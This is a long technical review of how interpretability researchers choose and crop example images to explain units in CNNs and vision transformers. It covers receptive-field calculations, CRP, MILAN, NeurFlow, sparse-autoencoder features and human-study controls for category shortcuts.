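The occlusion task can reveal differences between displays under other conditions. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* to test MACO, a new way of making synthetic images. MACO keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail found in natural photographs and optimises only how that detail lines up. They chose units from the output layers of three networks, where each unit stands for a class such as broccoli or cowboy boots.

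Fel and colleagues first placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no references were right in 83% of trials, because the square in the correct answer often lay on the background. They therefore moved that square onto a different object or another part of the same object. This is closer to the eye-or-muzzle trial needed to test the original worry. The 83% doesn't apply directly to the 2021 study, whose units lay inside the network and whose participants scored only 60% without references, but the flaw in the method is the same.

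In the main experiment, 174 people each did 57 trials. Seeing MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with seeing no references. MACO images also helped significantly more than images made with Olah's method, which were not significantly better than no references. So the task can distinguish a better display from a worse one when the squares cover rival parts and each person does three times as many trials.

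One comparison in this experiment resembles the blurred condition. Half of the people who saw MACO images saw them with a transparency mask, which fades out the areas that mattered least to the unit during the optimisation. The mask made no significant difference, and the estimate was slightly better without it. This is a second case in which showing people where to look did not measurably help, although this test did detect other differences. However, synthetic images contain less irrelevant material than photographs, so a mask has less to remove.

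### What the blur left in

Even a more sensitive test of the blurred photographs would not have shown how much of an image people need, because the blur removes detail but keeps colours, large shapes and the layout of the scene. With a window of 21 pixels, a small eye becomes a smudge, but a dog on a lawn can still be recognisable. Participants could use the sharp patch for detail and the rest of the image for context. They still had the whole image, with one region marked, whereas a crop would remove the surroundings.

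The patch was also the same size for every unit and every photograph. If a unit responds to eyes and the dog in the photograph is fairly small, a square covering 16% of the picture holds the eye, the muzzle and most of the rest of the head, so the viewer still has to work out which of these activates the unit. In a close-up, the same square may cut a face in half. For a unit that responds to fur, the activation comes from all over the animal, and no single square contains most of it. Even with the patch in the best position, the blurred picture may no longer activate the unit strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues recognise the equivalent problem with their queries, where a covering square of fixed size and shape can't fit the important region exactly.

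Blurring also tells people where to look, which should help, but makes the rest of the picture harder to read, which may hurt if the surroundings are part of the feature. A score of 66% against 67% could result from both effects being small or from the two roughly cancelling out. None of the five conditions outlined the same patch and left the rest of the photograph sharp, which would have given people the hint without the loss of context.

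## Cropping images to the region a unit can see

Cropping an image to the whole receptive field of a single CNN neuron is safe because nothing outside that field can affect the neuron's activation. In one widely studied network, this crop removes 97% of the image for neurons in one layer and less than a quarter for neurons in another.

### How far a neuron reaches

The side of the small square window that a filter covers is its kernel size, and the distance from one window to the next is the stride. After a layer with a stride of 2, neighbouring values lie twice as far apart in the original image, so the windows of every later layer reach twice as far. The receptive field starts as a single pixel and grows with each layer:

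new size = old size + (kernel size − 1) × product of the strides of all earlier layers

VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, is a convenient example because its layers are uniform. Every convolutional layer has a kernel of 3 and a stride of 1. These layers form five blocks, and conv3_3 is the third convolutional layer of the third block. After each block, a pooling layer keeps the highest value in every two-by-two square, so its kernel and stride are both 2. Each convolutional layer therefore widens the region a unit can see by twice the product of the earlier strides, and each pooling layer widens it by that product.

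| Last layer of the block | Product of earlier strides | Old size + pooling + convolutions | Receptive field | Share of a 224-by-224 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 2 × 2 | 5 pixels | 0.05% |
| conv2_2 | 2 | 5 + 1 + 2 × 4 | 14 pixels | 0.4% |
| conv3_3 | 4 | 14 + 2 + 3 × 8 | 40 pixels | 3% |
| conv4_3 | 8 | 40 + 4 + 3 × 16 | 92 pixels | 17% |
| conv5_3 | 16 | 92 + 8 + 3 × 32 | 196 pixels | 77% |

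The same rule gives 11, 27 and 59 pixels at three depths of ResNet34, another image classifier. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) cropped their reference examples to these sizes in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*.

A whole photograph contains 31 times as many pixels as a neuron in conv3_3 can respond to. In conv5_3, the safe crop is nearly as large as the photograph, so the network's design justifies removing very little. But cropping would be most useful in later layers, because they tend to contain the units for whole objects, and "dog's eye" and "dog's face" are most likely to be competing explanations there.

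Each crop also applies to only one neuron. A channel has a neuron at every position, and together their receptive fields cover the whole image, so a researcher must choose a position before cropping. In a vision transformer, the calculation gives no crop because a unit can depend on the entire image from the first attention layer onwards.

### From a ranked photograph to a masked crop

Achtibat and colleagues turned this idea into a full procedure as part of their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). It has four steps.

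The first is to choose the photographs. The researcher can rank them by the channel's activation, either summed over all positions or taken at the highest one. Alternatively, Achtibat and colleagues rank them by relevance, which measures how much the channel contributed to the network's output. To calculate relevance, they start from the output for a class such as "dog" and work backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it:

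R(i←j) = (z(ij) / z(j)) × R(j)

Here R(j) is the relevance of neuron j, z(j) is its total input and z(ij) is the part of that input from neuron i. If neuron i supplied 6 of a total of 10, it receives 60% of neuron j's relevance. CRP adds a filter to this older technique by setting the relevance of every channel except the chosen one to zero at the layer of interest, so the relevance that reaches the pixels belongs to that channel alone.

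The second step is to find the neuron responsible, which is the position in the channel with the highest activation or relevance.

The third is to crop the photograph to that neuron's receptive field. Achtibat and colleagues find the field with another backward pass, which ignores the network's learned weights and divides each neuron's score equally among its inputs. Every pixel with a score above zero lies in the receptive field, and the crop is a box around those pixels. Pixels near the middle get higher scores because more paths connect them to the neuron, which also helps explain why influence within a receptive field fades towards its edges. If the neuron is close to the border of the photograph, part of its field falls outside, so the crop is smaller and often rectangular.

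The last step is to mask the crop. A backward pass from the channel's own activations produces a heatmap of the crop. The researchers smooth the heatmap and black out the parts of the crop where it falls below a threshold, which was 40% of the highest value in their published examples. This fourth step further reduces how much of the image is shown and, unlike step three, also marks the active region.

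Saving computation is no longer much of a reason to show people whole pictures. On a single graphics card, ranking 50,000 photographs for all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 took 21 minutes, and preparing the masks took another 28.

### What people missed in the whole photographs

Achtibat and colleagues give three examples of photographs that misled them. In one example, a channel's eight reference photographs included a bird with a red dot on its head and a drilling machine with a blue spark, both striking. After cropping and masking the photographs, they concluded that the channel was responding to the stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks on the right of the machine. Both could be described as fine lines, but a person who noticed the red dot and the blue spark would more likely have thought that the channel responded to bright colours.

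For another channel, one of the references showed a field of flowers. The strongest activation came from a few red and orange pots near the bottom left corner, which are easy to overlook in the full picture. The researchers say in a footnote that the whole images certainly distracted them too.

These cases show that whole photographs can mislead even experts about a unit. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and didn't have people guess the feature from whole photographs and from crops. The researchers also used their own heatmaps to decide the right answer. In the flower example, the crops only narrowed down the region, and the heatmaps indicated that red and orange were key.

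Even a masked crop can be hard to interpret. For a photograph of a koala, several of the most relevant channels pointed to the animal's face. Achtibat and colleagues could not tell what these channels detected, and thought three of them might respond to both the fur and the eye. Removing the rest of the picture did not resolve this ambiguity, which is the same as in the dog example.

How the photographs are chosen also matters, because cropping doesn't help if the photograph is unrepresentative. For one VGG-16 channel, the researchers ranked photographs in four ways and cropped all the results to the receptive field. Three rankings gave maritime scenes. The fourth, by the highest activation at any position, gave mostly dog legs with long fur. For a second channel, three rankings gave bow ties and neckties, while the ranking by summed activation gave round shapes and the colour orange.

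Achtibat and colleagues consider the dog legs misleading because the network used that channel mainly to recognise sea creatures and divers. Their objection is fair if the aim is to explain the network's decisions, but the dog legs are still evidence for predicting the unit's activation, since they activate one of its neurons more strongly than any maritime scene does. This matters for cropping because a crop needs a single position, and ranking by the highest activation is the natural way to get one. A person who saw only those eight crops would not have learned that the channel also responds to water.

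### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues also tested CRP on 125 crowdworkers, but asked them about the whole network rather than a unit. Participants had to decide whether a black border around a photograph had influenced the network's prediction.

The researchers trained two versions of VGG-16 on pictures with the border, which was 9 pixels wide and covered about 15% of the image. For the first network, they added the border only to training pictures from 30 classes, so that the network could use it as a shortcut. For the second, they added it to every picture, so it gave no information about the class. In the test pictures for the first network, removing the border lowered the output for the correct class by at least 20%. For the second network, removing it changed the output by less than 2%.

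Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 14 pictures, seven from each network. Four groups of 25 saw ordinary heatmaps, with a different established method for each group, and the fifth group saw explanations made with CRP. All participants also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% (± 1.9) | 77.0% | 70.7% |
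| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 56.6% (± 2.9) | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% (± 2.7) | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% (± 3.4) | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP | 80.9% (± 3.4) | 76.1% | 64.1% |

The margins here are one standard error, and guessing would give 50%. Assuming participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the CRP group knew it in about 62% of trials and the Grad-CAM group in about 27%. The CRP group was better at noticing the border's influence (89% correct) than at ruling it out (73%). CRP helped participants most, but they rated it the least clear of the five displays, so choosing the display they found clearest would have been a mistake.

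The advantage over heatmaps is large, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the examples' size. The CRP display showed the four most relevant channels of one layer, each with its own heatmap, a masked copy of the test picture, several masked reference examples and a label in words. The researchers drafted the labels with MILAN, a program from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) that describes units automatically, and refined them where necessary. Any part of this display could have raised accuracy. If a label mentioned a dark edge, a participant could answer without looking at the examples.

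The study could not measure the effect of cropping because it had no sixth group that saw the same display with whole reference photographs. Participants also knew beforehand that they were looking for a border, which is easier than working out an unknown feature. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

### Tighter regions

Because the receptive field is so large in late layers, researchers have looked for smaller regions that still explain the activation. Methods for finding them include CRP's heatmap and the spot-covering method of Zhou and colleagues.

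MILAN, the method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, needs less computation. It represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions where the activation is in the top 1% for that neuron. The researchers collected training data by showing these sets of images to crowdworkers, who described what the marked regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, so written descriptions of marked regions are practical on a large scale. Achtibat and colleagues object that the regions are imprecise. A late layer has only a coarse grid of positions, and stretching the grid to the size of the image blurs the boundaries.

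A third approach cuts each picture into pieces beforehand and ranks the pieces, instead of locating the activation inside the whole picture. CRAFT, a 2023 method by Fel, Picard and colleagues, extracts a network's concepts from such pieces. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with crops at 100%, 50% and 25% of the original dimensions. It slides a window across each photograph so that neighbouring crops overlap by half, which produces about 2,500 pieces per class. It then runs each piece through the network and keeps the 50 that activate the neuron most.

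If the percentages refer to the sides of the picture, the two smaller sizes cover 25% and about 6% of its area, and each photograph yields 59 pieces (1 + 9 + 49). The methods therefore differ a lot in how much work they take and in what they can leave out.

| Way of choosing the region | Extra work per photograph | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive field from the network's design | Almost none | Nothing that affects the neuron |
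| Covering small spots | About 5,000 runs of the network | Parts that can stand in for each other |
| CRP heatmap with a threshold | A backward pass | Parts with a weak influence |
| Highest activations, as in MILAN | Almost none | Surroundings that the neuron needs |
| Fixed crops, as in NeurFlow | 59 runs of the network | Features that no window fits well |

Covering one spot at a time can make two interchangeable parts both look unimportant, as with the dog's two eyes in the occlusion study.

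### Grass with and without animals

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives a clear example of how a tight crop can remove important context. One neuron in a scene-recognition network activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby. The marked regions lie on the grass, so a person who saw only those regions would reasonably answer "grass" and then wrongly predict that the neuron activates strongly on grass with no animals nearby.

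The mistake arises because the marking shows only the positions where the neuron is active, and each position is the centre of a larger receptive field. The animal can be some distance from that centre and still affect the activation, as long as at least part of it is inside the receptive field. A crop of the full receptive field would therefore show the grass and some of the animal, while a crop of the marked region might show only grass.

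MILAN's developers acknowledge that marked regions don't completely characterise a neuron's function. They use them because earlier work had obtained useful results from such regions alone, for example in finding neurons that can trigger particular predictions. MILAN sometimes ignores the marked region and describes the surroundings instead. Marking a region without cropping the picture therefore doesn't guarantee a description of that region, at least when a program writes it.

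Other units, like the grass neuron, respond to an object together with its setting. Besides the "animal on branch" channel, Achtibat and colleagues describe one they call "animal in dry grassland". For a photograph of a leopard, they traced its response partly to a lower channel for bushy, straw-like vegetation and partly to one for dots and spots. A crop showing only the leopard's coat would suggest a spot detector, and one showing only the grass would suggest a plant detector. Nobody has counted how many units combine an object with its setting, so it is unclear whether tight crops would mislead people about one unit in a hundred or one in five.

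### Crops and scale

Cropping can also change a unit's activation without removing anything important. Most image classifiers expect pictures of a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the obvious way to run a small crop through one is to enlarge it. Enlarging a 40-pixel crop from conv3_3 to 224 pixels makes everything in it 5.6 times as large. The receptive field of a conv3_3 neuron is still 40 pixels wide, so it now covers a region that was only 7 pixels wide in the original crop. If the neuron responds to stripes 4 pixels apart, the enlarged stripes are more than 22 pixels apart and may not activate it at all.

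Enlarging the crops distorts them most in the early layers, where cropping removes most of the image. Crops from later layers need less enlargement. A 92-pixel crop from conv4_3 grows by a factor of 2.4, and a 196-pixel crop from conv5_3 by only 1.1.

Networks can learn to tolerate some magnification. Kobayashi and Shouno trained their ResNet34 on random pieces of photographs that covered between 8% and 100% of the area, resized to the usual input size. A network trained this way may still recognise a dog in a magnified picture. But the activation of a particular channel can change even when the label stays the same, especially if the channel detects a pattern that depends on size, such as narrow stripes.

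Scale also makes one of NeurFlow's results harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues found that neurons in lower layers often activated most strongly on small crops, while neurons in higher layers did so on large ones. They interpret this as consistent with the common view that later layers detect more complex features. That is plausible, but if small crops are enlarged before entering the network, the magnification could produce some of the same pattern. Averaging activation across positions could too, because a neuron that responds to fur has a higher average on a small crop filled with fur than on the whole photograph, even if no single position responds more strongly.

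### Checking a crop against the network

Because a crop can lose context or change the scale, it is worth running it through the network before showing it to anyone. The cleanest way is to avoid enlarging it:

1. Record the activation of the chosen neuron on the whole photograph.
2. Replace everything outside the crop with a plain colour, leaving the crop at its original size and position.
3. Run this picture through the network and record the activation of the same neuron.
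4. Compare the two numbers.

If the crop covers the full receptive field, the activation must be the same whatever colour fills the rest of the image, and any difference means the calculated field is wrong. For a tighter crop, the difference shows how much the missing part contributed. The grass neuron's activation should fall sharply once the animal is cropped out, which would show that grass alone is a poor explanation. A reasonable standard for passing is MILAN's threshold, which requires the activation to stay within the top 1% for that neuron.

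The plain colour can affect the result, because its boundary with a tight crop creates a sharp edge inside the receptive field, and many neurons respond to edges. Repeating the check with a few different colours would show whether the edge matters. The comparison must also use the same neuron both times, because the average over the whole channel will change anyway now that most of the picture is blank.

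NeurFlow includes a version of this check, since Cao and colleagues rank each crop by the activation it produces on its own. CRP's examples may not pass, because CRP ranks each photograph by the activation the whole picture produces and then masks pixels inside the receptive field.

A crop that passes the check is enough for the neuron, but it should usually be enlarged for a person, since 40 pixels make a tiny picture on most screens. Enlarging all of a unit's crops by the same factor at least preserves their relative sizes. If tight crops of different sizes are all scaled to fill the same frame, a thin whisker and a thick rope can look alike.

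Kobayashi and Shouno's crops show how much the two standards can differ. Each crop contained the neuron's full receptive field, so it included everything in the image that affected the neuron. For the channel they examined at the 59-pixel level, each crop showed only 7% of the original picture, yet the 16 most strongly activating crops still looked inconsistent "at first glance". A common pattern in the centre became visible only when the researchers averaged the crops from every validation image that gave the neuron a positive activation. Even the average showed broad tendencies and few details. They concluded that their methods worked well for lower layers but less well for higher ones.

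## Image patches when a unit can see the whole image

The receptive field gives a safe crop for a neuron in a CNN but not for a unit in a vision transformer, where information passes between all parts of the image.

### How attention mixes the patches

A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of square patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-by-224 picture has 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, and each covers about 0.5% of the picture. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and updates all the tokens in every layer. Part of the update is attention, which adds a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

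new token(p) = old token(p) + Σ w(p, q) × v(q)

Here v(q) is a set of numbers computed from the token at patch q, and w(p, q) is the weight of patch q in the update of patch p. The weights used to update a patch add up to 1, and the formula for them never gives exactly zero. So after one layer, the token at a dog's eye depends at least slightly on the lawn in the far corner.

Many of the attention weights may be tiny, so a small region could account for most of an activation. But the network computes new attention weights for every picture, while a convolutional filter stays the same. A feature could depend on the eye alone in one photograph and on the eye and a distant lead in the next. Information also travels in steps, from the lead to the collar in one layer and from the collar to the eye in another, so the attention weights of one layer don't show everything that contributed to the activation.

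A highlighted patch shows where a feature is active, but the patch may not be what activated it. This can also happen in a CNN, as with the neuron that responded to grass only near animals. The animal had to be inside that neuron's receptive field, whereas in a transformer it could be anywhere in the image.

Some features depend little on what their patch looks like. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6,600 features from all layers and found some that encode spatial position. If a feature is active at the top left of every picture, its patches may have nothing visible in common, and cropping them removes the only clue, which is their position in the picture.

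Other patches hold information about things outside them. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) traced one feature of a whole image back to the patch features that supported it. The highest-ranked was an "elsewhere" feature, which is active away from an object but indicates that the object is present. In a photograph of a bird, a crop around the active patches might show only sky. The tracing is a single worked example, so it doesn't show how common such features are. Large vision transformers can also store information about the whole image in a few background patches. Some newer models have register tokens, extra tokens that belong to no patch, where the network can store this information instead.

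### Ranking patches but showing whole pictures

Much recent work on vision transformers examines features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate model that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each token as a sum of a few of them:

token ≈ b + Σ z(k) × d(k)

Here d(k) is the direction of feature k, z(k) is its activation at that patch, and b is a constant. Training pushes most activations to zero, in the hope that each remaining one stands for something a person can recognise.

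In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues applied this method to CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. They trained each autoencoder on the model's second-to-last-layer activations for ImageNet photographs. The CLIP autoencoder had 24,576 features, 32 times as many as there are numbers in a token.

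To display a feature, they rank individual patches by activation, find the photographs containing the top patches, and lay a heatmap of the feature's activation over each one. Ranking patches avoids the problem with averaging, but people still see the whole photograph.

A single patch would clearly be too little to understand some of the features they describe. One CLIP feature is active on photographs of car accidents and crashed planes, and on cartoons of crashes. Another is active on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not on the Belgian flag, which looks similar to the German one. People wouldn't recognize either idea from a 16-pixel square of dented metal or grey stone.

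Stevens and colleagues found no single feature for accidents in DINOv2, only features for particular visual details, such as crumpled metal in photographs. A patch or small crop might be enough to explain those features. So how much of an image a person needs to see may depend on how the model was trained as well as on the layer, although this comparison is based on features the researchers found by browsing.

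### What suppressing a feature can test

Stevens and colleagues argue that attractive example images only suggest a hypothesis about what a feature represents, and they test that hypothesis by changing the feature inside the network. In one demonstration, a classifier built on CLIP labels a photograph "blue jay". The user selects patches on the wing, and the example images for the most active feature suggest that it represents blue feathers. When the user reduces that feature, the label changes to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

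A second set of demonstrations uses DINOv2 and a program that labels every patch. Suppressing a "sand" feature in all patches changed the labels of the sandy ones to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Suppressing a feature that seemed to represent cars also removed a van, which suggests that "car" was a slightly too narrow description. More example images might not have corrected it if none contained a van.

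However, these tests show only that later parts of the network use the "blue feathers" feature to choose between two birds. They don't show whether blue in the highlighted patch or blue elsewhere on the bird activated the feature. The evidence also consists of selected examples, and users can push a feature's activation below zero, which is a stronger change than removing it.

A less selective test produced much weaker effects. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a CNN that classifies aircraft, then set each of eight features to zero, one at a time, on the 50 patches that activated it most. The predicted aircraft never changed, even when he suppressed a feature everywhere in the picture. The network and task were different, so this doesn't contradict the blue jay demonstration, but a single striking change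 of label is weak evidence about features in general.

### When a perfect crop is still ambiguous

Gu and colleagues point out that two features can be active on nearly the same patches and mean different things, because colour and texture occupy the same pixels. Cropping the image cannot solve this problem. In one of their examples, the strongly activating and contrasting photographs of birds suggested that the feature represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight.

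Their solution is to change the feature and turn the result back into a picture. They edit the tokens as follows:

edited token = token + (γ − 1) × z(k) × d(k)

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting γ to 2 doubles it. The edit applies only to the smallest group of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. A separate decoder then produces an image from the edited tokens. For the tail feature, raising the activation made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than pose.

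To measure whether these pictures help, they chose 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and model, with five pairs of test photographs per feature. The photographs in each pair were similar overall, but the feature was much more active in one of them. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick that photograph, not a person. The strong examples had an overlay colouring the active patches. The table gives the judge's accuracy for three datasets with the model DINOv3.

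| Evidence shown | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strong examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strong examples and edited pictures | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strong and contrasting examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Contrasting examples helped more than the edited pictures did. Adding contrasting examples to the strong examples raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points across all eight combinations of dataset and model. Then adding the edited pictures changed accuracy by −0.7 to +1.8 points. The edited pictures are also an imperfect guide, because when Gu and colleagues fed them back into the model, the activation of a patch feature moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases.

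The experiment doesn't compare crops with whole pictures, because none of the displays showed the active patches on their own. On 200 bird features, the coloured overlay scored 70.6% and an outline around the active patches scored 67.0%. The overlay also shows how strongly each patch is active, which may be why it did better. But strong examples scored only 63.4% in another comparison with 200 bird features from the same model, so results on samples of this size vary by several points.

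The researchers also excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. This was sensible for comparing birds, but it removed many of the features most likely to activate in one part of an image because of something in another, so the scores provide little evidence about such features.

### Captions for separate patches

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also automates the test in which participants marked patches as low, medium or high. A captioning model describes each square of a grid over each image. A language model proposes an explanation of the feature from the captions for five strongly activating images and the feature's activation in each square. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the activations in ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

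*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that the size of the squares strongly affects the explanations this procedure produces. Each caption describes only what is inside its square, so the caption for an active square of grass would probably leave out a nearby animal. The language model also receives the captions for the other squares, which may mention the animal, but it has to infer the connection from a list of separate descriptions.

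The researchers compared this score with other measures of sparse autoencoders, such as how accurately they reconstruct tokens, how few features they use at once, and whether a feature has a single meaning. The single-meaning score came from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), which used a large user study to align its evaluation with human perception. None of the measures correlated with the new score or with each other. A researcher therefore can't assume that an autoencoder with good technical scores will have active patches that are easy to explain.

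### How much of the activation comes from the active patch

Sharma directly measured how much the active patch contributes, though in a CNN, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Its filters are so wide that each position in its last stage can also receive input from the whole image. That stage has a 7-by-7 grid, so each position corresponds to about 2% of the image. Sharma blurred either the most active patch or the 3-by-3 block around it and recorded how far the feature's activation fell at that position. As a control, he did the same around a random patch.

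| Blurred region | Average drop in activation | Predicted aircraft changed |
|---|---|---|
| Active patch | 0.310 | 1.5% |
| Random patch | 0.033 | 0.5% |
| Block around the active patch | 1.578 | 22.0% |
| Block around a random patch | 0.286 | 4.5% |

Blurring the active patch had far more effect than blurring a random one, so the highlighted location is informative. But blurring the whole block had five times the effect of blurring the active patch alone. Either the feature depends largely on the surroundings, or the neighbouring patches can partly replace the missing detail. Sharma concludes that the evidence for a feature is often spread over the selected patch and its context.

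The features differed a lot. For one that mostly responds to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, blurring the single patch caused 46% of the drop caused by blurring the block. For one that responds to the windows of business jets, the figure was only 8%. The difference makes sense because a row of windows extends over several patches. A fixed crop of one patch would therefore suit the landing gear feature better than the window feature.

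These numbers don't show what share of the activation disappeared, because Sharma reports the drops without the original activations on the same scale. He also chose the eight features by hand. A random block sometimes included the active patch, which exaggerates the effect of the control.

### Measuring how much activation survives

Sharma's test removes the active patch. To decide how much of a picture to show, it is more useful to do the reverse and keep the patch while replacing everything else. The earlier check for CNN crops carries over, except that no crop comes with a guarantee, so the researcher has to try several sizes:

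1. Record the feature's activation at its most active patch in the original picture. Call it A.
2. Replace the entire picture, including that patch, and record the activation at the same position. Call it B.
3. Put back only the active patch, in its original place, and record the activation again. Call it C.
4. Calculate the share that survives, (C − B) / (A − B).
5. Put back larger blocks around the patch until the share reaches a chosen threshold, such as 80%.

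The replacement can be a plain colour, a strong blur or patches from unrelated photographs. With a transformer, the researcher can also leave out the other tokens, because attention works with any number of them. As with the CNN crops, trying more than one replacement is worthwhile. Toolkits such as *Prisma* (2025) already record activations layer by layer, and each block size takes only one more run of the network.

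The sparse autoencoders that Gu and colleagues trained keep an average of 32 features per token and set the rest to zero. A feature could therefore drop to zero because other features became stronger, even if its own value hardly changed. For autoencoders like these, the researcher should record the feature's value before this selection.

Suppose a feature's activation is 8 at a patch on a dog's eye and 0 when the whole picture is replaced. The activations in this table are invented.

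| Patches kept | Extent | Activation | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye patch only | 0.5% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 3 by 3 | 4.6% | 3.2 | 40% |
| 5 by 5 | 12.8% | 6.8 | 85% |
| Whole picture | 100% | 8.0 | 100% |

The heatmap would peak on the eye, and a person who saw only that patch would say "eye". In the check, the eye alone produces a fifth of the activation. The 5-by-5 block is 80 pixels wide and might include most of the face, so it is the crop to show, perhaps with the eye patch outlined.

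If the activation recovers only when almost the whole image is restored, the cause is either spread across the image or far from the active patch. It then helps to also measure the activation with the active patch replaced and everything else kept.

| Active patch alone | Everything except the active patch | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The patch or a small crop |
| Low | High | The surroundings, probably the whole picture |
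| Low | Low | A crop that includes both, with the patch marked |
| High | High | Examples of each, since either is enough |

An "elsewhere" feature should fall in the second row, because a viewer can't tell from a patch of sky that the picture contains a bird. The result can differ between photographs for the same feature, so the researcher should repeat the check on perhaps 20 of them. If a 5-by-5 crop passes on 18, crops are a reasonable default, and the researcher should look at the other two photographs whole.

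Features that encode position can pass the check and still mislead people. The patch stays in its original place during the test, so the feature still activates, but a person who sees only the cut-out patch can't tell where in the image it came from. Showing the patch in its original place inside an empty frame the size of the image would show its position without showing the rest of the image.

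## Object category as a shortcut in full-size images

People recognise the subject of a whole photograph almost at once, and that may be enough to do the forced-choice task. Suppose a unit responds to fish scales. Nearly all the photographs that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least will show something else, perhaps dogs. Given a new photograph of each, a person can pick the fish without noticing the scales, and will score as well as someone who understands the unit.

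The example comes from Colin and colleagues, who tried to block this shortcut while comparing neurons with learned directions. The final version of their article appeared in 2026. An earlier version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), included a partly different set of experiments.

### Neurons against directions

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a single neuron is the right thing to explain. A network may need to represent more patterns than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers call this superposition. A direction that combines several neurons might represent just one of those patterns.

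For the first network, ResNet50, Colin and colleagues started from the 80 neurons that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had tested, with small changes to suit their method. They took the 300 photographs that activated each neuron most and used CRAFT to approximate the layer's activations for each photograph as a weighted sum of ten directions, much as a sparse autoencoder does. None of the weights can be negative, and many end up close to zero. They then compared each neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest across its 300 photographs.

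The earlier version also tried keeping the direction that was most often the strongest across 2,900 photographs. With this selection method, people did no better with directions than with neurons. The advantage reported below therefore applies to directions chosen in a particular way, not to learned directions in general.

The researchers recruited 481 people online for three experiments, and 133, 130 and 129 of them passed the quality checks in Experiments I, II and III. Each person did 40 trials, with either neurons or directions. Experiment I used the standard display of nine strong and nine contrasting photographs. Experiment II added a control for object category, and Experiment III used the same control with a second network, VGG16.

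### Ruling out the monkey

In one trial from Experiment I, the contrasting photographs made it obvious that the neuron was not a monkey detector, but the strong references had no common pattern that the researchers could easily put into words. A participant could still reject the query that went with the monkeys and choose the other one, having learned only one thing that the neuron doesn't respond to.

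Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had described choosing by elimination in this way. Familiar objects make this very easy, because people can recognise nine images of monkeys without studying each one. In the fish example, the person uses the other panel instead, recognising what the strong references show and picking an image of the same thing.

To control for this, Colin and colleagues looked up the ImageNet labels of the strong references and searched for a set with matching labels among the 400 photographs that activated the unit least. If they couldn't find one, they moved up a level in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, and searched again. A search that began with "beagle" would widen to "hound", then "hunting dog", then "dog". Within four rounds they found matches for every unit but one, which they left out.

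For a unit that responds to dog faces, the contrasting photographs might now show dogs from behind instead of lorries. Such photographs are closer to the near misses that Borowski and colleagues' experiments lacked.

The wrong query has to match too, because otherwise the person still chooses between a fish and a dog. The 2024 version describes a search for ten matching photographs per trial, enough for nine references and a query, but the final version mentions only nine. If the wrong query came from outside the matched set, people could still have used much of the shortcut despite the control.

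### Accuracy with and without the control

| Experiment | Network | Category control | Directions | Neurons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 83.5% (± 1.4) | 78.8% (± 1.5) | 4.7 points |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 85.1% (± 1.4) | 76.2% (± 1.6) | 8.9 points |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 81.5% (± 1.5) | 77.1% (± 1.6) | 4.4 points |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. People did significantly better with directions in all three experiments, and for ResNet50 the gap nearly doubled when the researchers added the control.

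However, each experiment had different participants, so the two ResNet50 gaps come from four separate groups of about 65 people. The gap widened by 4.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points by a rough calculation from the published margins. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the true change could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points.

The changes within each column are even less certain. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points with neurons and rose by 1.6 with directions, but two groups of people can differ by about 4 points on nearly the same task. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured about 83% accuracy for ResNet50 neurons with the same protocol and almost the same units, while accuracy in Experiment I was 78.8%. The researchers reasonably treat this as a successful replication.

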